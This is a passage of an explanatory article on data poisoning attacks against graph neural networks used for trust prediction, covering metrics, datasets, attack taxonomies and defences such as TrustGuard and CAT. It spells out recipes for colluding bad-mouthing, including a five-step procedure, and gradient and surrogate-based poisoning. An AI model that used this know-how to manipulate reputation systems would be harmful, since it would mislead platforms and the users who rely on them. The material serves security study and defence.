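# Data poisoning attacks on graph neural networks: trust-oriented and GNN-oriented designs and how their effects are measured

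## Graph neural networks, trust networks and data poisoning

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, or network, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them. The nodes may be people and the edges friendships, or the nodes may be bank accounts and the edges transfers. A GNN computes a list of numbers for each node, called its embedding, from the attributes of the node and its neighbours. Further layers turn the embeddings into predictions.

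Trust networks are one kind of graph on which researchers use GNNs. Some review sites and trading platforms let users declare that they trust or distrust one another. A GNN trained on these declarations can estimate whether one user would trust another whom they have never rated, and a platform can use the estimate to rank reviews or flag a risky trading partner. But anyone with an account can add declarations, and adding false ones to spoil what the model learns is a data poisoning attack. False ratings are already common. *TrustGuard* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Yelp that around 16% of its restaurant ratings were dishonest.

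### Message passing on a four-person network

Edges in a trust network are directed. If Ben trusts Ana, the edge runs from Ben (the trustor) to Ana (the trustee) and implies nothing about Ana's opinion of Ben. An edge may also have a label, such as "distrust" or a score, and a timestamp showing when the trustor declared it.

GNNs compute embeddings by message passing, which Wang and colleagues break into three functions. A message function fixes what travels along each edge, an aggregation function merges the messages that arrive at a node, and an update function combines the result with the node's old embedding. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write one round like this:

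$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the embedding of node $v$ after $k$ rounds and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours.

In a small invented example, Ben and Chloe trust Ana, Ana trusts Ben, and Dan trusts Chloe. Each user starts with a single number instead of a full embedding. The message is the trustor's number, with a minus sign if the edge records distrust. The aggregation is a plain average of the messages a user receives, and the update moves the user's number halfway to that average. Nobody has rated Dan, so Dan's number does not change.

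| User | Start | Messages received | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.8 from Ben, 0.6 from Chloe | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 from Ana | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | 0.4 from Dan | 0.50 |
| Dan | 0.4 | none | 0.40 |

After one round, Ana's number depends on Ben and Chloe. A second round brings in Dan, because Chloe's 0.50 was calculated partly from Dan's 0.4. Each further round reaches one step further out, and model builders differ on how many rounds help. In *TrustGuard*, Wang and colleagues cite two or three as the usual optimum. The same group's later model, CAT, did best with one. *CAT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, for the 2026 NDSS security symposium) attributes this partly to noise from remote neighbours and partly to starting embeddings that already carried wider information.

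Now suppose Dan adds a false declaration of distrust in Ana. Ana receives a third message, −0.4, which lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.33, and her number after the first round is 0.27 instead of 0.45. Ben's number after that round is the same as it was without Dan's declaration. In the second round, Ana's lower number is passed on to Ben, whose number is then 0.38 instead of 0.475, although nobody has made a new statement about Ben.

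Real models replace these hand-picked rules with learned functions. Training adjusts the functions' weights until the predictions fit the known edges. A false edge in the training data can therefore distort the messages, as above, and also give the model a wrong example to fit. The embeddings are also longer (64 numbers in CAT). In TrustGuard, every user gets one embedding from the ratings they received and another from the ratings they gave, and a further layer merges the two. Simple models average all messages with equal weight, while others use attention, which learns how much each neighbour should count.

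### Snapshots and streams

The example did not depend on when the ratings were made. A graph without dates is static, and Wang and colleagues note in *TrustGuard* that a model built on a static graph can go wrong by using later interactions to predict earlier ones.

One remedy, the discrete-time approach, is to divide the history into a sequence of snapshots, each a static graph. TrustGuard divides it at regular intervals; the alternative is to divide it after a fixed number of events, so that busy periods produce more snapshots. Papers also differ in what a snapshot contains. In TrustGuard it contains only the interactions from its own interval, while *T3former* (2025), a paper on classifying temporal graphs, defines it cumulatively. If Ben rates Ana in March and Chloe rates Ana in April, TrustGuard's April snapshot holds only Chloe's edge, but *T3former*'s would hold both.

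The continuous-time approach represents the graph as a stream of edges in time order instead of dividing it into snapshots. Each edge is stored with its two nodes, its exact time and possibly some features. Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, argue that this suits social networks better, because edges there can appear at any moment and new people keep joining. An attacker who poisons a stream has to give each false edge a precise time, rather than just choosing which snapshot interval it falls in, and an odd time may itself look suspicious.

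Many models for streams keep a memory of each node, which is simply a stored list of numbers that summarises the node's history. In the design of Rossi and colleagues the list is all zeros when a user first appears. When Ben rates Ana, the model builds a message for Ana out of Ana's stored numbers, Ben's stored numbers, the time elapsed since the last interaction and the features of the new edge. A recurrent network, a component that merges a new input with an old state, then turns this message and Ana's old numbers into new ones:

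$$s_{\text{Ana}}^{\text{new}} = \text{mem}(\text{message},\ s_{\text{Ana}}^{\text{old}})$$

The model updates Ben's numbers in the same way. To make a prediction about Ana later, it can start from the stored list instead of replaying Ana's entire history. *AnchorRM* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, still describes the memory in much the same way.

Two details of the model matter for understanding attacks on it. First, if the model updated its memory with an edge before predicting that edge, it would already have the answer. Rossi and colleagues avoid this by updating the memory only from earlier batches of events, and they chose batches of 200 as a compromise between speed and keeping the memory current. Second, a user's memory becomes outdated when the user is inactive. The model therefore combines it with the memories of the user's neighbours, some of whom have probably been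 active more recently. This is message passing with stored histories in place of fixed attributes.

A false edge in the stream thus changes the stored memory of both its endpoints, and the change persists for a while. For example, if a model kept 70% of the old memory at every event, about a third of the false edge's contribution would remain three events later ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). A trained model learns how much to keep, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

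Some continuous-time models, such as CAT, do not use a memory. CAT encodes the time gap between an interaction and the user in question with a cosine function, and on its largest dataset it passes messages only from a user's 30 most recent neighbours.

### Trust prediction and its datasets

Trust prediction means estimating, from a trust network observed up to some moment, whether or how much one user will later trust another. The model's output depends on the labels in the data, and in *CAT* Wang and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the data record only declarations of trust, the task is link prediction, where the model predicts whether there will be a trust edge from one user to another. If the data also record how strong the trust is, the task is edge classification, where the model predicts the level of trust on the edge between a given pair.

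Link prediction needs negative examples. The CAT experiments use random pairs of unlinked users, as many as there are trust edges, and label them as distrusted. Most of these pairs are presumably strangers, so a high score means that a model can tell them apart from pairs with declared trust. That is different from, and I would guess easier than, identifying which acquaintance will cheat.

The best-known data for link prediction come from Epinions, a consumer review site whose members could mark one another as trusted. The site combined this "web of trust" with review ratings to decide which reviews to show, according to *Epinions social network*, an entry in Stanford University's SNAP collection of network data. There are several versions of the dataset. SNAP's has 131,828 users and 841,372 edges (about six per user), some of which record distrust. The version in the CAT experiments has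 9,163 users, 311,158 trust edges (about 34 per user) and 265,189 ratings of products in 25 categories. The CAT robustness tests use only Epinions because its trust edges have timestamps, which the paper's two smaller review-site datasets (Ciao and CiaoDVD) lack.

Bitcoin-OTC is the usual example for edge classification. It was a marketplace where people traded Bitcoin anonymously and rated each other afterwards to guard against fraud. SNAP's *Bitcoin OTC trust weighted signed network* lists 5,881 users and 35,592 ratings on a scale from −10 (total distrust) to +10 (total trust). The ratings run from November 2010 to January 2016, according to Netzschleuder's *Bitcoin OTC trust network*. TrustGuard reduces the scale to two labels, trust and distrust. Since 89% of the ratings are positive, a model that always answered "trust" would be right 89% of the time but would never identify distrust.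 *Graph Neural Networks for Trust Evaluation* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures such as balanced accuracy for imbalanced data like these. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two labels, so that model would score 50%.

To test a model on Epinions, researchers sort the trust edges by date, train on the earliest 70% or 80%, and split the rest between validation (for tuning) and the final test. Some users in the later portions have no interactions in the training data, and *CAT* (Wang and colleagues) calls them unobserved users. *TCHG* (Liao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer trust-prediction model, applies the term to pairs of users. A pair is unobserved if at least one member is missing from the training graph or lacks earlier evidence.

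### MRR, average precision and AUC

The CAT paper scores link prediction with three measures, all between 0 and 1, with higher being better. The one that matters most for the attack results is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each true edge in the test set, the researchers draw 100 false candidates at random, have the model score all 101, and note the rank of the true edge. MRR is the average of 1 divided by that rank:

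$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

If three true edges rank 1, 2 and 5, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.567. An attack that pushes the first edge from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the MRR to 0.4, a relative loss of 29%. Pushing the third edge from rank 5 to rank 50 lowers it only to 0.507, a loss of 11%. MRR is therefore much more sensitive to small drops at the top of the list than to large drops lower down. A model that ranked the 101 candidates at random would score about 0.05.

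Average precision (AP) works on one pooled list of true and false edges, sorted by the model's score. Precision is the share of true edges among those above a cut-off, and recall is the share of all true edges that lie above it. AP adds up the precision at each cut-off, weighted by the gain in recall:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})P_n$$

If four candidate edges are ranked true, false, true, false, precision is 1 at the first true edge and 2/3 at the second. Each true edge accounts for half of the recall, so AP is the mean of these two values, 0.83. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. This holds for three of the four true-false pairs in the same list, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

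These measures can move in opposite directions. On the 70% split of Epinions, CAT's MRR drops from 0.6025 for observed users to 0.4082 for unobserved ones, and its AUC drops from 0.9677 to 0.8933, but its AP rises from 0.9383 to 0.9527. This is probably because AP depends on the share of true edges in the pool, which is roughly the AP a random ranking would get. Guardian, the first GNN for trust prediction, has an AP of 0.80 on unobserved users even though its AUC is 0.59, not far above chance. This suggests that true edges heavily outnumber false ones in the unobserved pool, in which case AP overstates how well every model performs on it.

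Results from different papers also need to be compared with care. On the 80% split, Liao and colleagues report an MRR of 0.8811 for observed users and 0.7018 for unobserved users, while the CAT paper reports 0.6778 and 0.3987 for its own model. The two papers word their definitions of an unobserved case differently, so their scores are hard to compare directly, though some of the gap may be real progress.

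### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning first by when they happen. Poisoning attacks happen during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. Evasion attacks happen after training, when the attacker alters the input to the model without changing the model itself.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some of the training examples so that the model learns to associate it with a particular answer, then adds the same pattern to any test input they want to receive that answer. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. On a graph, the pattern, or trigger, can be a single node or a small subgraph. Dai and colleagues give the example of a drug-evaluation model that classifies a useless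 molecule as effective because it contains the trigger. Ordinary poisoning needs no trigger, and researchers measure its effects on unaltered test data.

In *CAT*, Wang and colleagues set evasion aside, arguing that an attacker has no input to tamper with because their model receives only a pair of users at test time. This holds if the graph stays frozen after training, but it is less convincing for a live platform. In the design of Rossi and colleagues, the memory keeps updating after training, so a false edge added later could still shift predictions without any poisoning of the training data. *CAT* later discusses evasion as a possible threat and suggests filtering out suspicious edges before the model processes them.

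### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and power, and a robustness figure means little without all three. The attacker may try to lower the model's overall performance (an untargeted attack) or to make it get chosen cases wrong (a targeted attack). Dai and colleagues note that a targeted attacker may also want the model to behave normally on everything else so that nobody notices.

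The standard terms for an attacker's level of knowledge are white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model. NIST also classes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defences and designs the attack to get around them, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

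Definitions of black-box and grey-box attacks vary when applied to graphs. The stronger attacker in the CAT paper can study the whole trust network, including its statistics and how it changes over time, but does not know the model's architecture or parameters and cannot query it. Dai and colleagues would call this attack black-box because they classify attacks by access to the parameters. By NIST's wording, it looks closer to grey-box, since the attacker has the training data. An attacker who doesn't know the model usually trains a surrogate to stand in for it and plans the attack on the surrogate.

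An attacker's power consists of which changes they can make and how many. On a graph, they may be able to add or delete edges, alter the attributes of nodes, or insert new nodes. Deleting another user's declaration of trust would require breaking into that person's account or the platform's servers, whereas opening new accounts and rating people from them is easy. Dai and colleagues make this point about online shops. Papers usually limit the number of changes with a budget, stated as a perturbation rate, which is the number of changed edges relative to the original number. Many also add an unnoticeability constraint, which is meant to keep the changes from looking abnormal. In *TrustGuard*, Wang and colleagues assume that most users are honest, because few people would join a system full of dishonest ones.

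### Trust-oriented and GNN-oriented attacks

In *CAT*, Wang and colleagues divide the attacks that a trust-prediction model should withstand into two classes. Trust-oriented attacks operate locally, on individual nodes. The attacker manipulates particular trust relationships to ruin or inflate the standing of particular users, for example by bad-mouthing (giving false negative ratings to a well-behaved user) or good-mouthing (giving false positive ratings to an undeserving one). GNN-oriented attacks typically operate globally. The attacker, who may have access to the full graph, strategically alters its structural patterns to exploit weaknesses in how GNNs learn. The division predates *CAT*. The same group's *TrustGuard* separates "trust-related" attacks from "adversarial" ones along the same local and global lines, and Luo and colleagues distinguish attacks on trust evaluation from attacks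 on GNNs. Both classes are usually carried out through data poisoning. In the CAT experiments, both add false trust edges to the training data but use different methods to choose them.

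## Trust-oriented attacks: false ratings from colluding accounts

People manipulated online ratings long before anyone trained a GNN on them. Reputation systems turn the ratings a member receives into a score that others can see. Researchers who study these systems named the main frauds, and papers on trust prediction use the same names. *TrustGuard*, by Wang and colleagues, takes its definitions partly from work by Chen, Guo and Bao on trust between internet-connected devices.

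Bad-mouthing lowers a well-behaved user's score through false criticism. Good-mouthing, also called ballot-stuffing, raises the score of a user who has not earned it. Wang and colleagues mention in *CAT* that Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, has recognised this kind of boosting as a threat to its platform. An attacker with ordinary accounts can only add positive or negative edges to the graph, so most other frauds are variations on bad-mouthing and good-mouthing.

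In an on-off attack, the attacker alternates between honest and dishonest behaviour, so a system designed to detect steady misconduct may miss it. The victim's score drops during each dishonest spell and can partly recover afterwards. The attacker's own standing stays respectable, which keeps its ratings influential in systems that give more weight to trusted members.

Collusion means that several accounts attack the same target. Honest raters easily outvote a single account, but ten accounts can submit ten false ratings of the victim. Wang and colleagues consider collusion more destructive than solo attacks and therefore test the colluding versions of bad-mouthing and good-mouthing. Recommender systems have the same problem with fake profiles, which researchers call shilling attacks. *Trust-GRS*, a 2025 paper on defending GNN-based recommenders, attributes these systems' greater vulnerability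 to fake profiles partly to the way they aggregate information from neighbours.

### Five false ratings against five honest ones

Guardian takes a plain average of a user's incoming messages, and so does TrustGuard when its defence is off. Suppose Ana has received five ratings, all honest and positive, with trust counted as +1 and distrust as −1. Colluding accounts then start declaring that they distrust her.

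| False ratings | Calculation | Ana's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (5 − 1) / 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (5 − 3) / 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (5 − 5) / 10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | (5 − 10) / 15 | −0.33 |

With $n$ honest positive ratings and $f$ false negative ones, the average is $(n-f)/(n+f)$. Five false ratings therefore cancel five honest ones and bring the average to zero, and the model cannot distinguish the false ratings from the honest ones.

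Each additional false rating does less damage, with the first lowering Ana's average by 0.33 and the fifth by only 0.11. An attacker with a fixed number of false ratings and no particular target would therefore do more total harm by spreading them thinly over many users. An attacker who wants to ruin Ana's reputation has to keep adding ratings despite their shrinking effect. For a user with 50 honest ratings, it would take 50 false ones to bring the average down to zero.

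A real model averages more than the ratings. In TrustGuard, each message concatenates the rater's embedding with a learned encoding of the rating. Five distrust ratings have the same effect on the average of the rating encodings whoever gives them, but their effect on the average of the rater embeddings depends on who the attackers are. If Ana's honest raters all have 0.8 at some position in their embeddings and the attackers have 0.7, the average at that position drops only to 0.75. Attackers with 0.1 would pull it down to 0.45, and the model would then represent Ana as someone with different acquaintances, regardless of how they rated her.

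### How TrustGuard and DGTEN build the attack

The Bitcoin-OTC data and the data from Bitcoin-Alpha, a similar marketplace with 3,775 users, do not label fraudulent ratings, so researchers add false ratings themselves.

For bad-mouthing, Wang and colleagues randomly select 10% of the good users in the test data, meaning users with more positive than negative edges. For good-mouthing, they target every bad user in the test data because there are so few. Each targeted user receives as many false edges as they have real ones. In the on-off version, the attackers bad-mouth their victims in odd-numbered snapshots and behave honestly in even-numbered ones. TrustGuard chooses the accounts that give the false ratings using a procedure from a 2020 paper by Duan and colleagues on detecting anomalous links.

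Usman and Lee (2025), in *DGTEN*, give a more explicit recipe. DGTEN is a later trust-prediction model for the same two datasets, and the attack on it works like this:

1. Sort users into good and bad according to whether they receive more trust or more distrust.
2. Draw 10% of the good users at random as victims of bad-mouthing, or 10% of the bad users as beneficiaries of good-mouthing.
3. Count all the edges of each target, both incoming and outgoing. That is the number of attackers the target gets.
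4. Choose the attackers from the other users, starting with those farthest from the target by shortest path.
5. Let each attacker add one new edge to the target, negative for bad-mouthing and positive for good-mouthing, without duplicating an existing edge.

For the on-off version, Usman and Lee run the full bad-mouthing attack in one snapshot and add no ratings in the next. A patient fraudster might instead use the off phase to earn trust with honest ratings.

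Step 3 makes the attack harsher than the five-against-five example. The attackers match the target's total number of edges, but all their false edges are incoming. If Ana has received five ratings and given five, she gets ten attackers, and her average falls to −0.33. More generally, a victim who has received $a$ ratings, all positive, and given $b$ ends up with an average of

$$\frac{a-(a+b)}{a+(a+b)} = -\frac{b}{2a+b}$$

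which is never above zero. TrustGuard's attack is probably just as harsh. Wang and colleagues do not define "degree" where they describe the attack, but the average degree they list for Bitcoin-OTC, 12.1, is what one gets by counting both given and received ratings.

Both papers assume that most users are honest. This assumption can hold for the network as a whole and still fail around the victim, where false ratings equal or outnumber honest ones. Wang and colleagues limit the number of added edges to the victim's degree because more would distort the graph and be easy to detect. But even at that limit, the victim's edges double, and a user who receives that many negative ratings after a long record of positive ones is already fairly conspicuous.

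The total number of added edges is also large. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees of all users add up to twice the number of edges. Doubling the degree of a random tenth of the users would therefore add about 20% more edges, or roughly 7,100 on Bitcoin-OTC. The real number depends on which users appear in the test data and how active they are, and TrustGuard does not report it.

### Why the attackers come from far away

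Usman and Lee do not directly explain why they prefer distant attackers. The closest they come is to remark, when describing their defence, that attacks commonly connect a target to malicious or dissimilar neighbours. Their reasoning rests on homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to be linked. The share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, one measure of homophily, is 0.90 for Bitcoin-OTC and 0.94 for Bitcoin-Alpha. In networks like these, a user many steps away is probably unlike the victim, and as the example with 0.1 and 0.7 showed, a dissimilar rater shifts the average more. TrustGuard cites earlier experiments in which attacks on GNNs tended to link a target to nodes with different features and labels. Choosing distant attackers is also practical because they cannot already have rated the victim.

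Recruiting distant users also makes the false edges easier to catch, because the attack then adds edges between dissimilar users, and TrustGuard and DGTEN both defend themselves by giving such edges less weight. A real conspirator might instead recruit among the victim's regular trading partners, or trade with them first, but neither paper tests this.

The simulated attackers are existing users with real histories, so the attack resembles the use of hijacked accounts more than newly opened ones. Users on the edge of the network are far from almost everybody, so the same few accounts may attack many victims. Because TrustGuard's embeddings also reflect the ratings a user gives, the false ratings distort the attackers' embeddings too, and this affects predictions about users who did nothing wrong in the original data.

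### Damage on the Bitcoin networks

TrustGuard's main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits data with few examples of distrust. It compares the model's answers with the true labels:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{T_+T_- - F_+F_-}{\sqrt{P_+P_-A_+A_-}}$$

$T_+$ and $T_-$ are the numbers of correct "trust" and "distrust" answers, and $F_+$ and $F_-$ are the numbers of wrong ones. $P_+$ and $P_-$ count how often the model predicts each label, and $A_+$ and $A_-$ count how often each label really occurs. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

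To measure the effect of the attacks, Wang and colleagues trained on the first seven snapshots and tested on the eighth, or on the last three together, averaging five runs. They compared the full TrustGuard model with a version that replaces its defence with a plain average. The defence raised MCC by 6.85% under colluding bad-mouthing, 4.83% under colluding good-mouthing and 7.21% under on-off attacks. They plotted the scores under attack but did not give the numbers, so these gains are the most exact figures available. The gains measure how much performance the defence recovers rather than how much the attacks reduce it.

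Still, the gains give a rough idea of the damage. If the defence at best restores the clean score, the undefended model scored at least 6.4% below it under bad-mouthing (1 − 1/1.0685). The same calculation gives at least 4.6% for good-mouthing and 6.7% for on-off attacks. Comparing TrustGuard with two static models, Guardian and GATrust, gives a rough upper limit, because the undefended TrustGuard under attack still scored higher than they did without an attack. In separate clean tests on Bitcoin-OTC, TrustGuard had an MCC of 0.389 and Guardian 0.351, which is 9.8% lower. If the gap was similar here, the undefended model scored between 6% and 10% below the clean score under bad-mouthing. The attack itself may account for less than that, because the plain average might be a slightly worse way of combining messages even on clean data.

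Usman and Lee instead emphasise that DGTEN's MCC under on-off attacks was up to 11.63% higher than the baseline's. This comparison shows which model did better under attack, but not how much performance either model lost.

All of these scores cover the whole test set, so they are poorly suited to judging an attack on particular people. Suppose a tenth of the test ratings concern victims, and the attack makes the model wrong about half of the victims' ratings it would otherwise have got right. Overall accuracy would fall by only about 5%, although the attackers would have achieved most of what they wanted. MCC can also drop only slightly when the attack does serious harm to a victim such as Ana. A more direct measure would be how far the predicted trust in the victims fell.

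### Why bad-mouthing does more harm than good-mouthing

Under a plain average, the two attacks have equal and opposite effects. For example, five false positive ratings raise a user with five honest negative ones from −1 to 0. Yet Wang and colleagues found that bad-mouthing did more harm on both datasets. They attribute this to most ratings in these networks being positive, so that additional positive ones change little, and to trust being easier to lose than to gain. The second reason is a familiar observation about people, but their experiments do not test whether the model has learned it.

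Good-mouthing did less damage than bad-mouthing even though, in the undefended model on Bitcoin-OTC, its false edges counted for more in their targets' embeddings. A false edge had an average weight of 0.362 among its target's messages under good-mouthing and 0.249 under bad-mouthing. The weight is presumably higher because bad users have fewer other ratings, and the damage smaller because they appear in fewer of the test cases. The attacks also differ in the number of targets (bad-mouthing targets a tenth of the good users, good-mouthing all of the bad ones), and without the total number of false ratings in each attack, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in damage comes from size alone.

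The training labels may be another reason, since the model is also trained to fit each false rating. DGTEN weights examples in inverse proportion to the frequency of their label, so the rare distrust ratings count as much in total as the common trust ratings. TrustGuard also uses a weighted loss to handle the imbalance. Bitcoin-OTC has only 3,563 distrust ratings, so if a slander attack added 7,100 false ones, two-thirds of the distrust examples would be fake. The same number of false trust ratings would make up only 18% of the trust examples. This calculation is crude, because it uses the whole dataset and the rough total from earlier, but it fits the result.

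The on-off results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that dividing the history into snapshots dilutes an attack, since the ratings from one period contribute only part of a user's final embedding. For example, if Ana's average is 0 in four of the seven training snapshots and 1 in the other three, equal weighting gives her 0.43. But TrustGuard learns its weights, and it tends to give more weight to snapshots with more interactions, so an attacker who strikes in busy periods might avoid much of the dilution. The defence also recovered slightly more under on-off attacks than under ordinary bad-mouthing, which would be surprising if the pauses had made the attack much weaker.

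### CAT's version, with dated edges

For TrustGuard, a false edge only has to be assigned to a snapshot. CAT and Medley, a continuous-time trust-prediction model from 2021 with no built-in defence, use exact times, so Wang and colleagues had to give every false edge a date to attack them. They drew these dates at random from the distribution of the original ones, so each period's share of the edges would stay about the same after the attack.

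They used only colluding bad-mouthing because they considered it more disruptive than good-mouthing. To set the size of the attack, they varied the total number of false edges from 5% to 20% of the original number of edges, instead of fixing the share of victims as before. It is unclear how they divided the false edges among the victims.

Matching the overall distribution does not make each individual date plausible. A user who joined late could receive false ratings from years before they arrived. In CAT this might have a side effect, because the model dates each user by their earliest interaction and measures the time gaps of all their other interactions from there. If it computes that date after the poisoning, one early false edge would shift every time gap for that user. (This follows from the model's design, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.)

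Random dates can also weaken the attack. CAT uses at most 30 recent neighbours on Epinions, so an old false edge to an active user may never enter the average, though it remains a training example. An attacker who dated all the false edges late would get more of them into the messages, but would also create a visible burst. On a working platform, the site normally records the time itself, so the attacker usually cannot backdate ratings. To reproduce the historical distribution, the attacker would have to run the campaign for as long as the period the data cover.

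Medley's results show how an undefended model fares under this version of the attack:

| Medley on Epinions | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, observed users | 0.4762 | 0.4552 | 0.4367 | 0.4155 | 0.4079 | 14.3% |
| MRR, unobserved users | 0.1979 | 0.1894 | 0.1791 | 0.1756 | 0.1715 | 13.3% |
| AUC, observed users | 0.9440 | 0.9399 | 0.9431 | 0.9350 | 0.9239 | 2.1% |
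| AUC, unobserved users | 0.7806 | 0.7474 | 0.6941 | 0.6820 | 0.6596 | 15.5% |

For observed users, the attack mostly affected the top of the ranking. MRR fell by a seventh while AUC hardly changed, so Medley still ranked most true edges above most false ones but put them first less often. Predictions for unobserved users suffered more, with AUC falling from 0.78 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. These users had no genuine ties in the training data, so much of the loss probably comes from what Medley learned about trust in general rather than from false ratings of the users themselves.

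### False distrust in a network without distrust

Bad-mouthing requires negative ratings, but the Epinions dataset in the CAT experiments records only declarations of trust between users. Wang and colleagues do not explain how a false link would express a bad opinion. The rule for choosing victims also does not work on this dataset, because without negative ratings every user with a trust link counts as good, and a good-mouthing attack has no bad users to promote.

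The false links could either have a distrust label or be ordinary trust links from accounts with no reason to trust the victim. CAT could handle distrust labels, because its design includes separate codes for trust and distrust on an edge. If the false links are trust links, the attack would be closer in form to good-mouthing, despite being called bad-mouthing, and would do its harm by training the model to predict trust between strangers.

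Wang and colleagues call the injected edges "malicious trust relationships", the same phrase they use for the edges in their GNN-oriented attack. The phrase is weak evidence that the edges are ordinary trust links rather than distrust links, because the group's *TrustGuard* paper treats distrust as one level of a trust relationship.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of a surprising result is better evidence that the false links expressed trust. CAT's MRR for observed users rose slightly above its clean value at the higher attack rates, and they investigated why at the 15% rate. The false links had reduced the number of disconnected parts of the network from 100 to 2, while clustering (how often a user's neighbours are also linked to each other) barely changed, at 0.131 against 0.133. They argue that the better-connected network made it easier for trust to propagate. They also found a 25.68%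 overlap between the false and genuine links in how similar the linked users were, and conclude that some of the false links were structurally harmless. Distrust links would connect the network just as well, but it would be odd for trust to propagate through them.

The training procedure supports the same conclusion. CAT and its rivals already learn from random pairs labelled "distrusted", and a false declaration of distrust from a distant user is almost the same as one of these. As a training example, it would teach the model very little that was new or wrong. A false declaration of trust between strangers directly contradicts those pairs. Medley's 14.3% loss is therefore easier to explain if the links were positive, although negative links could still have done damage through the messages.

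So the false links were probably ordinary trust links. The edge list that CAT's public code produces would confirm or refute this inference. If it is correct, Medley's losses show the effect of filling a network with false trust links, and they cannot be compared with the effects of bad-mouthing on the Bitcoin networks. Bitcoin-OTC records both distrust and exact times, so researchers could use it to test Medley against real bad-mouthing with dated edges. CAT would be harder to test there because it builds its contexts from products and product categories, which the Bitcoin data lack.

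## Surrogate models and gradient-guided attacks on static graphs

Unlike colluding raters, a GNN-oriented attacker looks for the graph changes that will harm the trained model most overall. The attacker must therefore estimate the effect of a false edge before adding it.

Researchers developed most of the methods on static graphs for node classification, in which a model sees the classes of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. The usual test graphs are citation networks, in which nodes are papers, edges are citations, the words of each paper are its attributes, and the classes are research fields. In trust prediction, edges are both the model's input and what it predicts, so a false edge can do damage that these experiments do not measure.

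### Planning the attack on a stand-in

An attacker can't test changes on the victim model, partly because of secrecy but also because poisoning happens before training. As Dai and colleagues point out, the victim's weights do not exist yet when the attacker chooses which edges to change. Even an insider who knows the architecture has to predict the result of training. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model on the same data, or whatever part of it they can see, finds the changes that damage the surrogate most, and relies on the damage transferring to the victim.

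Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed when this works. They experimented on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces rather than graphs, but the reasoning is general. Suppose the attacker shifts the data by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, where the loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. In the simplest case, the victim's loss then rises by roughly

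$$\Delta L_{\text{victim}} \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the data. Its length $\lVert g\rVert$ measures how sharply the victim's loss rises under the worst small change, and $\varphi$ is the angle between that worst direction and the one the attacker took. The attacker gets the full effect if the two directions coincide, half of it at 60 degrees, and none at a right angle. The surrogate's stability also matters, because a complex surrogate can have a bumpy loss that varies with the training sample, and the attacker may exploit a bump that the victim's loss does not have. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models typically made better surrogates.

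The evidence that attacks on graphs transfer between models is mixed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced Nettack, an attack on chosen nodes. They planned it on a simplified version of the graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic and very common GNN. The changes also harmed a full GCN and two other kinds of model after retraining, on every dataset they tried. But *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compared Nettack with an attack designed around a different family of classifiers, and found Nettack stronger only against GCN. Against LINE, a method that learns embeddings without message passing, Nettack reached a false negative rate (the share of positive cases the classifier misses) of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the other attack.

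Recent tests show similar limits. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) gave each attack one surrogate and kept it fixed across victim models. On the Cora citation network, poisoning with Nettack at one changed edge per target made a GCN misclassify 33% of its targets, while GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence, misclassified 7%. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), edges chosen using a single GCN mostly failed against an ensemble whose members train on separate parts of the graph. The paper attributes this partly to the partitioning, which dilutes any fixed set of false edges, and partly to the attack, which targeted a single GCN instead of the ensemble. An attacker who knew about the ensemble might do better, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

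### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker's best choice of changes depends on how the later training turns out, which in turn depends on the changes. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

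- $G$ is the original graph and $\hat G$ the poisoned one.
- $\Phi(G)$ is the set of poisoned graphs that the attacker's budget and other constraints allow.
- $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
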